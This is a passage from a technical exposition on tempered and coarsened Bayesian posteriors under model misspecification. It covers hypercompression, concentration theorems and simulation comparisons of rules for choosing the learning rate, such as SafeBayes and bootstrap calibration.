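where D(θ) is the divergence from the observed frequencies to hypothesis θ. The ordinary posterior has the same form with n in place of α. With a correction for smaller samples, the coarsened posterior is close to a tempered posterior with learning rate

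η = α / (α + n)

The data then count as n × α / (α + n) observations. With α = 100, the first 100 tosses count as 50, the first 10,000 count as 99, and no number of tosses counts as more than 100. For the fair coin and the 40% and 60% hypotheses, the standard deviation of the log odds is as follows.

| Tosses | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
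| 1,000,000 | 405 | 41 | 0.04 |

The coarsened reasoner's swings are largest at about 100 tosses, when it gives one hypothesis a probability above 95% in 13% of runs. After that the swings shrink, and its beliefs drift back to the even odds of the prior. Even odds are sensible here, since the data favor neither hypothesis.

The cap also applies when one hypothesis is better. Suppose the coin lands heads 52% of the time, so that "60%" is closer to the truth than "40%". Each toss favors "60%" by 0.016 in log odds on average, so 100 tosses' worth of evidence gives odds of 5 to 1. In the long run, the coarsened reasoner's probability for "60%" settles at about 84%, while an ordinary Bayesian is practically certain after 10,000 tosses. Miller and Dunson defend this lack of concentration by arguing that corrupted data always leave some uncertainty about the true distribution. They acknowledge that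 the posterior will be too spread out if the model is better than expected.

The choice of α therefore matters, and it has to be based on knowledge of how wrong the model is likely to be. In Miller and Dunson's example, experimenters test whether a success rate is exactly 50% or some other value, and believe that flaws in the experiment could shift the observed rate by about 2 percentage points. This gives α = 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. If the true rate is 50% but flaws shift the observed rate to 51%, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects 50%, with odds of about two million to one against it after 100,000 trials. The coarsened probability of "exactly 50%" instead levels off near 96%. When the observed rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls below 1%.

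Coarsening also stops the posterior from drifting steadily in one direction. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two skewed groups and fitted a mixture of normal distributions with an unknown number of components. No finite number of normal distributions reproduces a skewed group exactly, so the ordinary posterior favored more and more components as the sample grew. The coarsened posterior settled on two. A fixed learning rate would only have slowed the growth, because the improvement in fit from an additional component would eventually outweigh the penalty for adding it.

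The coin example suggests a compromise. The swings shrink if η falls faster than 1/√n, while the evidence for a better hypothesis keeps growing if η falls more slowly than 1/n. A rate of n^(−3/4) meets both conditions, but evidence then accumulates very slowly, with 10,000 tosses counting as 10 and 100 million as 100. Any rate that depends on n also loses the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required, because each new toss changes the weight of all the earlier ones. The reasoner therefore cannot simply use yesterday's posterior as today's prior.

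### A posterior that stays on bad hypotheses

A tie between hypotheses is a special case, since a small change to the coin breaks it. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that ordinary Bayes can fail even when one hypothesis is strictly closest to the truth and has a large prior. They studied classifiers that label each case 0 or 1. They turned each classifier into a hypothesis with a likelihood by assuming that it mislabels every case with the same probability θ, its error rate.

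Their model has one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones. Suppose the good classifier mislabels 20% of cases at random. Independently of those mistakes, 40% of all cases are easy, and every bad classifier labels them correctly. On the other 60%, the hard cases, each bad classifier guesses at random, independently of the others, so it mislabels 30% of all cases in the long run. The prior probability of the kth bad classifier falls only slightly faster than 1/k.

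Among 100 labeled cases, about 60 are hard. Each bad classifier gets all 60 right with probability 2^(−60), so there is probably one with a perfect record among the first 2^60 on the list. Its prior is roughly 2^(−60), and its likelihood is close to 1 if its error rate is close to zero. The good classifier has made about 20 mistakes, so its likelihood is about 2^(−72). The posterior therefore favors the lucky classifier by about 2^12, or 4,000 to 1. Giving the good classifier a prior of one half only doubles these odds.

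More data makes this worse. With 1,000 cases the lead grows to about 2^122. A classifier that was perfect on the first 100 cases will almost certainly have made mistakes by then, but others further down the list will have replaced it. The posterior keeps moving from one lucky classifier to the next, and each of them mislabels 30% of new cases.

Grünwald and Langford proved that for priors with such a heavy tail, the gap can reach 16 percentage points, with the best classifier erring on 20% of cases and the Bayesian one on nearly 36%. If the prior falls off faster, as a higher power of 1/k, their construction still works but the gap is smaller. They also showed that the gap has a limit. If the best classifier errs on 1% of cases, for example, a Bayesian who updates after each case errs on at most about 8% in the long run.

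### Hypercompression

This does not violate the regret bound described earlier, which says that a Bayesian mixture's forecasts can never score much worse than those of the good classifier. Here the mixture scores better. The score is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, measured in bits, so lower is better. A bad classifier scores 0.88 bits per case at its best error-rate setting, 30%, and the good classifier scores 0.72. In the mixture, the lucky classifiers all agree on easy cases and give the correct label a probability near 1, which adds almost nothing to the score. On hard cases they split about evenly, and a forecast of 50% scores one bit. Since 60% of cases are hard, the mixture scores about 0.60 bits per case.

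Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call it *hypercompression* when the mixture forecasts better than the best single hypothesis even though nearly all its weight is on much worse hypotheses. The name comes from data compression, where the score in bits is the length of the code needed to record the labels. The regret bound concerns only the mixture's forecasts, which can be good while the posterior is far from the closest hypothesis.

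Hypercompression can happen only if some average of the model's hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. This is impossible if the model is *convex*, meaning that it contains every average of its hypotheses. The set of all possible probabilities of heads is convex. Linear regression with normal noise, like many ordinary models, is not, because the average of two bell curves can have two peaks. Grünwald and van Ommen found that uneven noise was enough to produce hypercompression in simulated regressions.

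The harm depends on what the analyst wants. In the supplementary material to that paper, Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who wants only forecasts with a good logarithmic score. In the classifier example, that person should prefer the mixture, which scores 0.60 bits against the good classifier's 0.72. Someone who wants correct labels should prefer the good classifier, because the mixture makes 50% more mistakes. An analyst who wants to learn which classifier is best gets a wrong answer with high confidence.

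### Why a smaller learning rate helps

At η = 0.5, the lucky classifier still has a prior of 2^(−60) and a likelihood of 1. The good classifier's likelihood rises from 2^(−72) to 2^(−36), which puts it ahead by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million. Bad classifiers that have made a few mistakes are more common, and they narrow the lead, but even their combined weight falls further behind as cases accumulate. Tempering reduces the advantage of a lucky fit without changing the small prior probability of a hypothesis so far down the list.

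Grünwald and van Ommen give a more general explanation. Let P be the true process and θ\* the closest hypothesis. For every θ in the model, define a reweighted hypothesis:

new(x | θ) = P(x) × ( p(x | θ) / p(x | θ\*) )^η

At θ = θ\* the ratio is 1, so this hypothesis is the true process itself. At any other θ the formula gives a usable probability distribution as long as its total over all x is at most 1. (If the total is less than 1, the missing probability can go to an extra outcome that never occurs.) Now apply ordinary Bayes to the reweighted hypotheses. The factors P(x) and p(x | θ\*)^η are the same for every θ and cancel, leaving

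prior(θ) × p(x | θ)^η

Tempering a false model therefore gives the same posterior as ordinary Bayes in a reweighted model that contains the truth. The tempered posterior can be computed without writing down this model, which would require knowing P. No mixture can forecast better on average than the true process, so hypercompression is impossible in the reweighted model, and the posterior must concentrate around θ\* if the prior puts enough weight near it.

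The argument works only for learning rates up to a critical value, at which the total for some θ reaches 1. In the earlier example of a normal model with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, the critical value is 1/4. The reweighted hypotheses at that rate are exactly the normal distributions with variance 4, so tempering repairs the model completely. This is also the rate that gave 95% intervals the right coverage. (Ordinary Bayes concentrates in that example too, so a rate below the critical value is sufficient for concentration but not always necessary.)

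For the fair coin and the 40% and 60% hypotheses, the critical value is zero. If θ\* is "60%", the total for "40%" is the average of 1.5^η and 1.5^(−η), which is above 1 for every positive η. The same calculation explains when tempering can help in general. Let L be the log-likelihood advantage of θ\* over θ on a single observation. For small η, the total is at most 1 when η is below about

2 × (average of L) / (average of L²)

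A small average advantage with a lot of noise requires a low rate. In a tie, the average advantage is zero, so no positive rate is low enough.

A rate below the critical value slows learning. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate that the posterior takes about 1/η times as much data to get equally close to θ\*, so the best rate is usually just under the critical value. That value depends on the unknown true process, and finding a good rate from data is a separate problem.

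### What the concentration theorems assume

Ordinary Bayes has been proved to concentrate under some conditions even when the model is misspecified. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on one point, without assuming that the model is true. It also shows that exponential models, a large class including the normal and the Poisson, behave well under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) proves that in much larger models the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth, at a speed that depends on the model's complexity and on how much prior probability lies near those hypotheses.

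Grünwald and Langford reconcile such theorems with their own by noting that the proofs typically require a simple or convex model. A model with a fixed, finite number of parameters usually counts as simple. Their infinite list of classifiers is neither. Enlarging the model to include every mixture would restore concentration, but the mixture it concentrates on might still mislabel more cases than the good classifier does.

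Generalized linear models, such as logistic and Poisson regression, are among the safer cases. In these models, a weighted sum of predictors determines the distribution of the outcome. With the usual link between the sum and the distribution, the log-likelihood is concave in the coefficients. If no predictor is redundant, its average has at most one peak, so two sets of coefficients cannot tie for closest to the truth. If there is a peak and the number of coefficients stays fixed, the posterior concentrates on it at any fixed positive learning rate, including 1.

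These models also have a positive critical rate under fairly weak conditions. It is enough that the predictors and coefficients are bounded and that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. Near the peak, the averages of L and L² both shrink with the square of the distance from it, so their ratio does not go to zero. For linear regression, Grünwald and van Ommen cite bounds by Grünwald and Mehta that require only a finite third moment, which allows much heavier tails. These results do not guarantee fast convergence when there are many predictors. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, ordinary Bayes recovered only at a far larger sample size than a correct model would have needed.

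Tempering makes the theorems simpler even when the model is true. For ordinary Bayes in models with infinitely many parameters, the standard proofs require enough prior probability near the truth, plus other complicated conditions. With a learning rate even slightly below 1, the condition on the prior is enough. But Grünwald and van Ommen stress that no learning rate makes up for a prior that puts too little weight near the closest hypothesis. They conclude that, for independent observations, only such a prior or the compression described above can keep a posterior from concentrating. They also note that the proof for a rate chosen from data by their SafeBayes algorithm is narrower, because it assumes a limit on how strongly any observation can favor one hypothesis over another and applies to an average of the posteriors at successive sample sizes.

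Mildner has extended concentration results for tempered posteriors to dependent data and to models in which no hypothesis is closest because there is always a slightly better one. One consequence is that if the ordinary and tempered posteriors are both consistent, they concentrate on the same hypotheses, because tempering multiplies every hypothesis's log-likelihood by the same number and so leaves their order unchanged. On this account, the learning rate affects only how fast the posterior concentrates.

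The classifier example, in which η = 1 and η = 0.5 give different results, does not contradict this, because ordinary Bayes (η = 1) is not consistent there. Mildner's theorem requires that hypotheses which happen to fit the data much better than expected have very little prior probability, and this requirement gets weaker as the learning rate falls. After 100 cases, the classifiers with perfect records would need a combined prior below about 2^(−72) at η = 1, but theirs is roughly 2^(−60). At η = 0.5 the threshold is about 2^(−36), and their combined prior is well below it.

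The theorem also doesn't rule out the swings between the 40% and 60% hypotheses. Consistency in Mildner's sense means that the posterior weight on every hypothesis clearly worse than the best available shrinks to zero. If two hypotheses are equally good, the weight can still move between them forever. The theorem doesn't cover coarsened posteriors. Mildner allows the learning rate to shrink toward zero, but n times the rate must keep growing, and growing faster than the logarithm of n is enough. Under coarsening, that product never exceeds α.

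## Theory: why tempering barely changes predictions in large samples

A learning rate can give a parameter's interval the right width yet barely change the forecasts of new data. A forecast's spread combines the noise that each hypothesis predicts with the reasoner's uncertainty about which hypothesis is best. Tempering changes only that uncertainty, and little of it remains when data are plentiful. If every hypothesis is wrong about the noise, the forecasts stay wrong at any ordinary learning rate.

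Take again the analyst who assumes that observations are normal with variance 1 when their variance is really 4, and who has 100 observations and a flat prior. The posterior for the mean has variance 1/(100η), so the forecast for the next observation is a normal distribution around the sample mean with variance

1 + 1/(100η)

The next observation actually varies around the sample mean with variance 4.04, of which 4 comes from its own noise and 0.04 from the error in the sample mean.

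| Learning rate η | 95% interval for the mean | Its coverage | Forecast variance | Coverage of the 95% forecast interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.20 | 67% | 1.01 | 67% |
| 1/4 | ±0.39 | 95% | 1.04 | 68% |
| 1/10 | ±0.62 | 99.8% | 1.10 | 69% |
| 1/100 | ±1.96 | over 99.99% | 2.00 | 83% |
| 1/300 | ±3.39 | over 99.99% | 4.00 | 95% |

The learning rate that corrects the interval for the mean, 1/4, adds only about one percentage point to the coverage of the forecasts. Correcting the forecasts takes a rate of about 1/300, at which the 100 observations count as a third of one observation and the interval for the mean is almost nine times as wide as it should be. The conflict is worse with 10,000 observations, where η would have to be 1/30,000 and the interval for the mean would still be ±3.39 instead of ±0.04. Correcting the forecasts this way also depends on the flat prior. Under a normal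 prior with variance 1, the posterior variance can never exceed 1, so no learning rate raises the forecast variance above 2.

### The invariance theorem

In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that tempering barely changes forecasts in large samples for a large class of models. They compared the tempered posterior predictive with the *plug-in forecast*, the forecast of the single best-fitting hypothesis θ̂. They measured the difference by *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event.

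Fix any range of learning rates that starts above zero and ends below infinity. With probability approaching one, the distance between the tempered forecast and the plug-in forecast is at most

2 × max( ε + exp(−C n η ε² / M), ν )

for every η in the range. Here ε is the radius around the closest hypothesis θ\* within which the posterior has gathered, ν measures how far θ̂ still is from θ\*, and C and M are positive constants. The whole bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so all the rates in the range end up with practically the same forecasts. In the variance example, with only 100 observations, moving from η = 1 to η = 1/4 changes the forecast probability of any event by at most 0.7 percentage points.

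The proof makes two assumptions. The first, smoothness, is that hypotheses close to θ\* make forecasts close to those of θ\*. The constant M limits how quickly the forecasts can change with θ. The second, concentration, is that the tempered posterior puts all but an exponentially small share of its probability within a shrinking distance of θ\*, and that θ̂ also approaches θ\*.

Under these assumptions, hypotheses near θ\* give almost the same forecast, so averaging them gives almost the same result whatever their weights. Distant hypotheses may give very different forecasts, but they have too little posterior probability to move the average much. Changing η mostly shifts weight among the nearby hypotheses, so it barely changes the averaged forecast.

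This argument does not require θ\* to be the true process. If the model is false, the forecasts converge to those of the closest hypothesis and share its errors, so McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering the likelihood cannot restore calibration lost to misspecification. They prove a similar result for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which governs average logarithmic scores.

Their simulations suggest that tempering barely changes predictions even in moderate samples. They drew 1,000 datasets from a normal distribution with variance 1, fitted a model with the correct variance, and measured how far the forecasts were from the truth at rates η from 0.01 to 100. The average distance was nearly flat over a wide range of rates, and the rate below which forecasts noticeably changed seemed to fall like 1/√n. To test a wrong model, they fitted the same one to data from a Student-t distribution,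 which has heavier tails. The effect of η faded in the same way, but the distance from the truth never reached zero. They found the same pattern in a regression where about half the outcomes were unrelated to the predictors.

### Where the theorem does not apply

In small samples the learning rate can matter considerably. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the first three tosses come up heads, which happens in 22% of runs. The plug-in forecast then gives tails a probability of zero, and any finite learning rate does better if the prior gives tails a positive probability. In simulations of yes-or-no data, McLatchie and colleagues found that the choice of η still mattered in some datasets of 100 observations. In another simulation, where they centered the prior on the true value, low rates improved the early forecasts by giving a good prior more weight, but the advantage disappeared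 as data accumulated.

The theorem extends to learning rates that shrink as the sample grows, as long as they fall no faster than log(n)/n. This condition excludes Miller and Dunson's coarsened posteriors, in which the evidence never counts as more than α observations, so forecasts made with different values of α stay different no matter how large the sample gets.

It also excludes Grünwald and Langford's infinite list of classifiers, because the ordinary posterior there never concentrates on the good one. Tempering changes the forecasts a lot in that example and makes them worse by the logarithmic score, because the tempered posterior settles on the good classifier, which scores worse than the ordinary posterior's mixture.

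Neural networks violate the concentration assumption too. They are typically *singular* (*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, 2024), meaning that many parameter settings give the same forecasts, so the posterior has no single θ\* to concentrate around. McLatchie and colleagues state that their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks, though they suspect that much weaker ones would be enough.

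These duplicates alone would not undermine the argument, which only requires the hypotheses with most of the weight to make similar forecasts. A more serious problem is that many parameter settings can fit the training data equally well but give different forecasts for new inputs. Moving weight among those settings can change the overall forecast, and experiments have found gains from cold posteriors.

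### Choosing the rate by its forecasts

An analyst might try to choose η by *cross-validation*, which means leaving out each observation in turn, forecasting it from the others, and keeping the rate with the best average logarithmic score. In large samples the scores are too similar for this to work. Suppose the assumed variance of 1 is correct and there are 100 observations. Then η = 1 scores best on average, but its advantage over η = 1/4 is only 0.0002 per observation, and the chance error in the estimated difference is about ten times that. With 10,000 observations the chance error is about a hundred times the advantage.

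McLatchie and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets. In small samples it mostly chose a rate of zero, which gives the data no weight, or infinity, which removes the prior's influence and all uncertainty about θ. If the procedure has any chance of choosing infinity, the variance of the chosen rate is infinite, and they call the optimization problem ill-defined.

When the assumed variance is too small, cross-validation clearly favours an η so small that the posterior stops narrowing as the sample grows. If the true variance is 4, the forecast with the best score has a variance of about 4, so cross-validation pushes η towards 1/(3n), or 1/300 when n = 100. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found this pattern in simulated regressions with 100 to 5,000 observations. Their model omitted an important predictor,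 so the unexplained variance was 2 where the model assumed 1. The η chosen by cross-validation fell as n to the power −1.04.

When their model was true, the chosen learning rate was effectively infinite in about half of the datasets. The normal example shows how such a figure can arise. No learning rate can bring the forecast variance below 1, so η = ∞ is the best available choice when the data vary less than the model predicts, which happens in roughly half of all samples.

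Ray and colleagues then proved what a rate chosen from the data does to the posterior, for models with a fixed number of parameters:

- If n times the chosen rate keeps growing while the rate itself shrinks, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centered on θ̂, as it does at a fixed rate. If the rate falls as fast as 1/n, this can fail, because the prior never loses its influence.
- The posterior mean differs from θ̂ by an amount of order 1/(ηn). This is negligible next to sampling error only if η falls more slowly than 1/√n.
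- If the chosen rate is sometimes infinite, the limit is a mixture of a normal distribution and a single point at θ̂. An analyst who gets the infinite rate would report a credible interval of zero width.

These guarantees describe the shape and center of the posterior, but they do not ensure that its intervals or forecasts have the right coverage. The simulated pattern also does not always hold. Ray and colleagues fitted three regressions to data on the wages of 28,155 American men, and cross-validation selected an infinite rate for all three.

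Another way to choose η is a *posterior predictive check*, in which the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and counts how often they fit worse than the real one. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed taking the smallest η that passes. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proved that in linear regression with a fixed noise variance and a flat prior, the result of their check is the same at every η. In the variance example, the check would detect the misfit, but no η would pass. If the analyst also estimates the variance, using a standard uninformative prior, the result depends on η and the size of the problem but not on the data.

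### Tempering the forecast as well

Because the error lies in what each hypothesis forecasts, a repair has to change those forecasts. The *twice-tempered predictive* raises each hypothesis's forecast density to the power η before averaging over the tempered posterior:

forecast(y) ∝ average of p(y | θ)^η under the tempered posterior

Raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power 1/4 and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 4. In the example, the forecast variance at η = 1/4 becomes 4 + 0.04 = 4.04, which is the correct value. The 95% forecast interval then has 95% coverage, and so does the interval for the mean.

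Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, describe this construction but prefer a simpler one that tempers the forecast densities and keeps the ordinary posterior. In the example, the simpler construction has a forecast variance of 4.01 and coverage of 94.9%. Keeping the ordinary posterior loses almost nothing because its spread contributes so little to the forecast. It also means the analyst does not have to recompute the posterior for every candidate η.

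Their algorithm sets η by coverage rather than score. It resamples the data with replacement many times, computes an upper forecast limit from each resample, and finds the fraction of the original observations that fall below the limit. It then adjusts η until this fraction matches the stated level. They tested it on normal data with assumed variances between 40% and 100% of the true one. The 95% limits had coverage of 94 to 96%, and the average η was close to the ratio of the two variances.

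This worked so well because the model had the right shape but the wrong scale. Wu and Martin also fitted a gamma distribution to log-normal data, which have a much heavier tail. The correct rate was 0.67 for a 90% limit, 0.51 for a 95% limit and 0.32 for a 99% limit. Tuning the rate separately for each limit brought coverage close to the stated level (from 94% to 99% for the 99% limit), but no single rate corrected the whole forecast distribution.

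The Poisson example is an even harder case for tempering. Tempering the forecast at η = 0.23 raises the probability of a zero from under 4% to about 7%, but the true probability is about 23%. It also moves the forecast's mean from 3.3 to about 5.

### A posterior built for forecasting

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) changes how the hypotheses are weighted but not what each one forecasts. The optimization behind Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores, whereas the new rule averages the forecasts and then scores the result. Hypotheses that each predict badly alone can therefore score well together.

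In the variance example, spreading θ over a normal distribution with variance 3 reproduces the true distribution of the data exactly. The new posterior therefore settles on that spread and keeps it however much data arrive. An ordinary posterior at η = 1/300 has the same spread. In both cases the spread is useless as an interval for the mean, because it describes how to mix the hypotheses to forecast well rather than how uncertain the mean is.

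The forecasts become calibrated in large samples if some mixture of the hypotheses equals the true process, and generally not otherwise. If the true variance were 1/4, no mixture would match the true process, because a mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 has a variance of at least 1. Tempering the forecast densities at η = 4 would still calibrate the forecasts by reducing their variance to 1/4.

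The new posterior has no simple formula, which made it hard to compute. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derived an approximation that standard sampling methods can handle and applied it to measurements of neutrons scattering off calcium nuclei. Physicists use a deliberately simplified model of this scattering, and the ordinary Bayesian 68% forecast interval contained only half of the measurements. The new posterior gave a more realistic forecast spread. Its range for one parameter, the softness of the nucleus's edge, also agreed closely with the values physicists have historically estimated, while the ordinary posterior put substantial probability below those values.

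## Simulations: choosing the learning rate from data

The ideal learning rate η depends on the unknown true process, so tempering needs a rule for choosing η from the data. Statisticians have proposed many rules for different purposes. In simulations, the best rules designed for coverage come close to achieving it when the closest hypothesis has the right value of the quantity of interest. When that value is wrong, no rule helps much, and the analyst has to replace the likelihood.

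### A regression that ordinary Bayes overfits

Grünwald and van Ommen built a regression problem in which ordinary Bayes goes wrong even though the model contains the right curve. For each observation they toss a fair coin. On heads, they draw a predictor x at random between −1 and 1 and set the outcome y to noise with mean zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The average of y is therefore zero at every x. The model includes polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise variance is the same at every x. The closest hypothesis is the flat line at zero, with a noise variance half that of the noisy points.

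In a sample of 100 observations, about half were noise-free points at (0,0), exactly on the line the analyst hopes to find. Ordinary Bayes nevertheless fitted a curve that bent to follow the noise in the other points. SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's rule for choosing the learning rate, picked a rate of about 0.4, and the tempered posterior's curve performed very well. Ordinary Bayes also did very well without the points at (0,0).

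The cause is the hypercompression described earlier. At x = 0, the ordinary posterior's forecasts are much narrower than those of the flat line, so they get an excellent logarithmic score on half of the observations. Elsewhere they center on the wrong value, but the resulting loss in score is smaller than the gain at x = 0.

In the main experiments, the outcome depended weakly on four predictors, and the model included up to 50. Up to about 100 observations, the squared prediction error of ordinary Bayes was about three times the best achievable. The posterior was also overconfident, implying smaller errors than actually occurred. When the model included 100 predictors, ordinary Bayes needed far more data to recover, while SafeBayes was hardly affected. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as in a control experiment with a correct model. This is about what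 one would expect when half the observations carry almost no information. In the control experiment, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Other common remedies did not solve the problem. Standard criteria for choosing the number of predictors, including cross-validation, performed very poorly on the same data. Ordinary Bayes worked with one widely used prior, but only until Grünwald and van Ommen increased the share of points at (0,0). Scattering those points slightly around (0,0) reduced the effect but did not remove it.

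Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their example is "evilly chosen". An analyst who plotted the data would probably have picked a better model, and they say that whether anything similar happens in real data needs further study. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) report two real datasets on which tempering clearly outperformed two standard Bayesian regression methods, the lasso and the horseshoe, whose priors favor coefficients near zero. These datasets show that the problem occurs outside artificial examples, but they are little evidence of how often. De Heide and colleagues also found that a lasso prior, which makes ordinary Bayes work in the original example, fails when the curve is a sum of sines and cosines, whereas a learning rate of 0.25 gave excellent results there with 50 observations.

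### Four rules for choosing η

We can compare the four best-studied rules on the earlier example, in which an analyst assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. With 100 observations and a flat prior, ordinary 95% intervals contain the true mean 67% of the time, and the ideal learning rate is 1/4.

SafeBayes looks for the rate at which the hypotheses in the posterior predict best, one observation at a time:

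1. Choose a grid of rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations.
3. Score every hypothesis by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to observation i, and average these scores under the posterior.
4. Add up the averages for all the observations, and keep the rate with the lowest total.

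Step 3 averages the scores of the hypotheses, whereas the usual way to score a posterior predictive is to average the forecasts first. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between a hypothesis that gave the next outcome a probability of 90% and one that gave it 10%. The averaged forecast is 50%, which scores 0.69, but the average of the two scores is 1.20. The two methods give the same score when the hypotheses agree. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior spread over conflicting hypotheses, which is the kind that makes hypercompression possible. When Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the forecasts first, the selected rate stayed close to 1 and the predictions did not improve.

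This rule does not aim at coverage. In the example with the wrong variance, the average score for the next observation after i observations is

constant + (error of the sample mean)² / 2 + 1/(2iη)

where the error is the distance from the sample mean to the next observation. Only the last term depends on η, and it is smallest at the highest rate on the grid. SafeBayes therefore always selects η = 1 and leaves coverage at 67%. The ordinary posterior already concentrates on the correct mean in this example, so SafeBayes has no reason to lower the rate.

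Holmes and Walker's rule compares how much the analyst learns from a typical observation with how much the analyst should expect to learn if the model were true. It measures the information in an observation x by

G(x) = average over the prior of (slope of log p(x | θ))²

and multiplies this by η² for a tempered update. The analyst then chooses η so that

η² × (average of G over the actual data) = average of G under the fitted model

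If the data vary more than the model predicts, the average on the left is larger and η comes out below 1. In the example, if the prior for the mean is centered on the true value and has variance v, η is the square root of (1 + v)/(4 + v). With v = 1, η is 0.63 and coverage is about 78%. With v = 100, η is 0.99 and coverage is about 68%. Even an extremely narrow prior gives an η of 0.5, twice the ideal rate. The rule correctly lowers η, but not far enough, and it lowers η less when the prior is vaguer.

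Lyddon, Holmes and Walker proposed the trace formula that the section on credible intervals called Fisher information matching. They start from a form of the *bootstrap*, a family of methods that imitate new datasets by reusing the observed one. The analyst gives the observations random weights, refits the model, and repeats this many times. In large samples, the refitted values of θ have the sandwich covariance V⁻¹KV⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature and K the score covariance. The inverse of this covariance is n × VK⁻¹V, and the inverse of the tempered posterior's covariance is n × ηV. Setting their traces (the sums of their diagonal entries) equal gives

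η = tr(V K⁻¹ V) / tr(V)

With one parameter this is V/K, the ideal rate, and the analyst can estimate it quickly from a single fit.

Syring and Martin's *generalized posterior calibration* tries out the coverage of candidate rates directly:

1. Fit the model to the data to get the estimate θ̂.
2. Draw many new datasets of the same size from the observed data, with replacement.
3. For each new dataset, compute the tempered posterior at the current η and its 95% credible region.
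4. Count how many of the regions contain θ̂. If it is more than 95% of them, raise η, and if it is fewer, lower it. Repeat with ever smaller adjustments until the rate settles.

In this procedure, the observed dataset stands in for the true process and θ̂ for the closest hypothesis. The procedure requires a new posterior for every resampled dataset at every candidate rate, which can take a long time. Onizuka adds that an analyst who also wants 90% regions has to run it again, and may get a different rate and therefore a different posterior. When Wu and Martin tested the procedure in 2020, no one had formally proved that it gives valid coverage.

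### How the four rules performed

Wu and Martin first tested the four rules on the normal model with a wrong variance, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. All four did well when the assumed variance was nearly right. As it moved further from the true variance, the coverage of SafeBayes and of Holmes and Walker's rule fell quickly, in line with the calculations above. The trace formula and bootstrap calibration kept coverage at 95% throughout.

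The results were different in a regression with four coefficients. The model assumed constant noise, but the noise depended on the first predictor. The standard deviation of the noise was 1 for the highest 5% of that predictor's values in all three cases. For the middle 90% and the lowest 5%, it was 0.5 and 0.25 in the mild case, 0.25 and 0.05 in the medium case, and 0.1 and 0.01 in the severe case. The table gives the coverage of joint 95% credible regions for the four coefficients, with the average learning rate in parentheses.

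| Uneven noise | Observations | SafeBayes | Holmes and Walker | Trace formula | Bootstrap calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 94% (0.92) | 93% (1.00) | 89% (1.18) | 95% (0.95) |
| Mild | 400 | 94% (0.93) | 94% (0.99) | 94% (0.99) | 95% (0.94) |
| Medium | 100 | 90% (0.90) | 89% (0.98) | 76% (1.33) | 95% (0.79) |
| Medium | 400 | 89% (0.93) | 88% (0.96) | 88% (0.97) | 94% (0.74) |
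| Severe | 100 | 87% (0.75) | 80% (0.94) | 38% (2.45) | 98% (0.54) |
| Severe | 400 | 84% (0.78) | 81% (0.89) | 69% (1.25) | 95% (0.53) |

Only bootstrap calibration still worked well in the severe case. The trace formula, which had been perfect with one parameter, made an already too narrow posterior even narrower. One likely reason is that it inverts a noisy estimate of K, which can produce very large numbers. With 100 observations, only about five come from the region where the noise is large. Coverage improved with more data but was still only 69% with 400 observations.

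The severe case also shows that bootstrap calibration, which selects a single learning rate, cannot always give every coefficient an interval of the right width. The theory of interval width implies an ideal rate of about 0.27 for the first coefficient and 1 for each of the other three. The selected rate of 0.53 gives the joint region the right coverage but makes the interval for the first coefficient too narrow and the others too wide. The mean squared error of the estimates was essentially the same under all four rules.

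Heavy-tailed noise caused much less trouble. Wu and Martin drew the noise from Student-t distributions, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. SafeBayes, Holmes and Walker's rule and bootstrap calibration all had coverage of 94% to 97%. The trace formula again chose rates that were too high, and its coverage fell to 81% in the worst case. This was an easy test for tempering because a learning rate of 1 was already about right. The model estimated the noise variance from the data, and the noise did not depend on the predictors, so V and K were equal for the coefficients in large samples. Skewed noise, and uneven noise unrelated to the predictors, were also harmless.

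### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Logistic regression misestimates Wu and Martin's medical threshold, the improvement above which most patients report feeling better, when the true curve isn't logistic. In their simulations, the true curve was a mixture of two S-shaped curves, and they moved the second further from the first to make the logistic model fit worse.

All four rules failed in the worst case. Their 95% intervals contained the true threshold in 73% to 75% of 500 datasets with 100 observations, and in only 23% to 29% with 400 observations. Bootstrap calibration cannot detect this error because it checks whether regions contain θ̂, which has the same bias.

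Wu and Martin therefore dropped the logistic model and used a *Gibbs posterior*, in which a loss function replaces the negative log-likelihood:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp( −η × number of patients that θ misclassifies )

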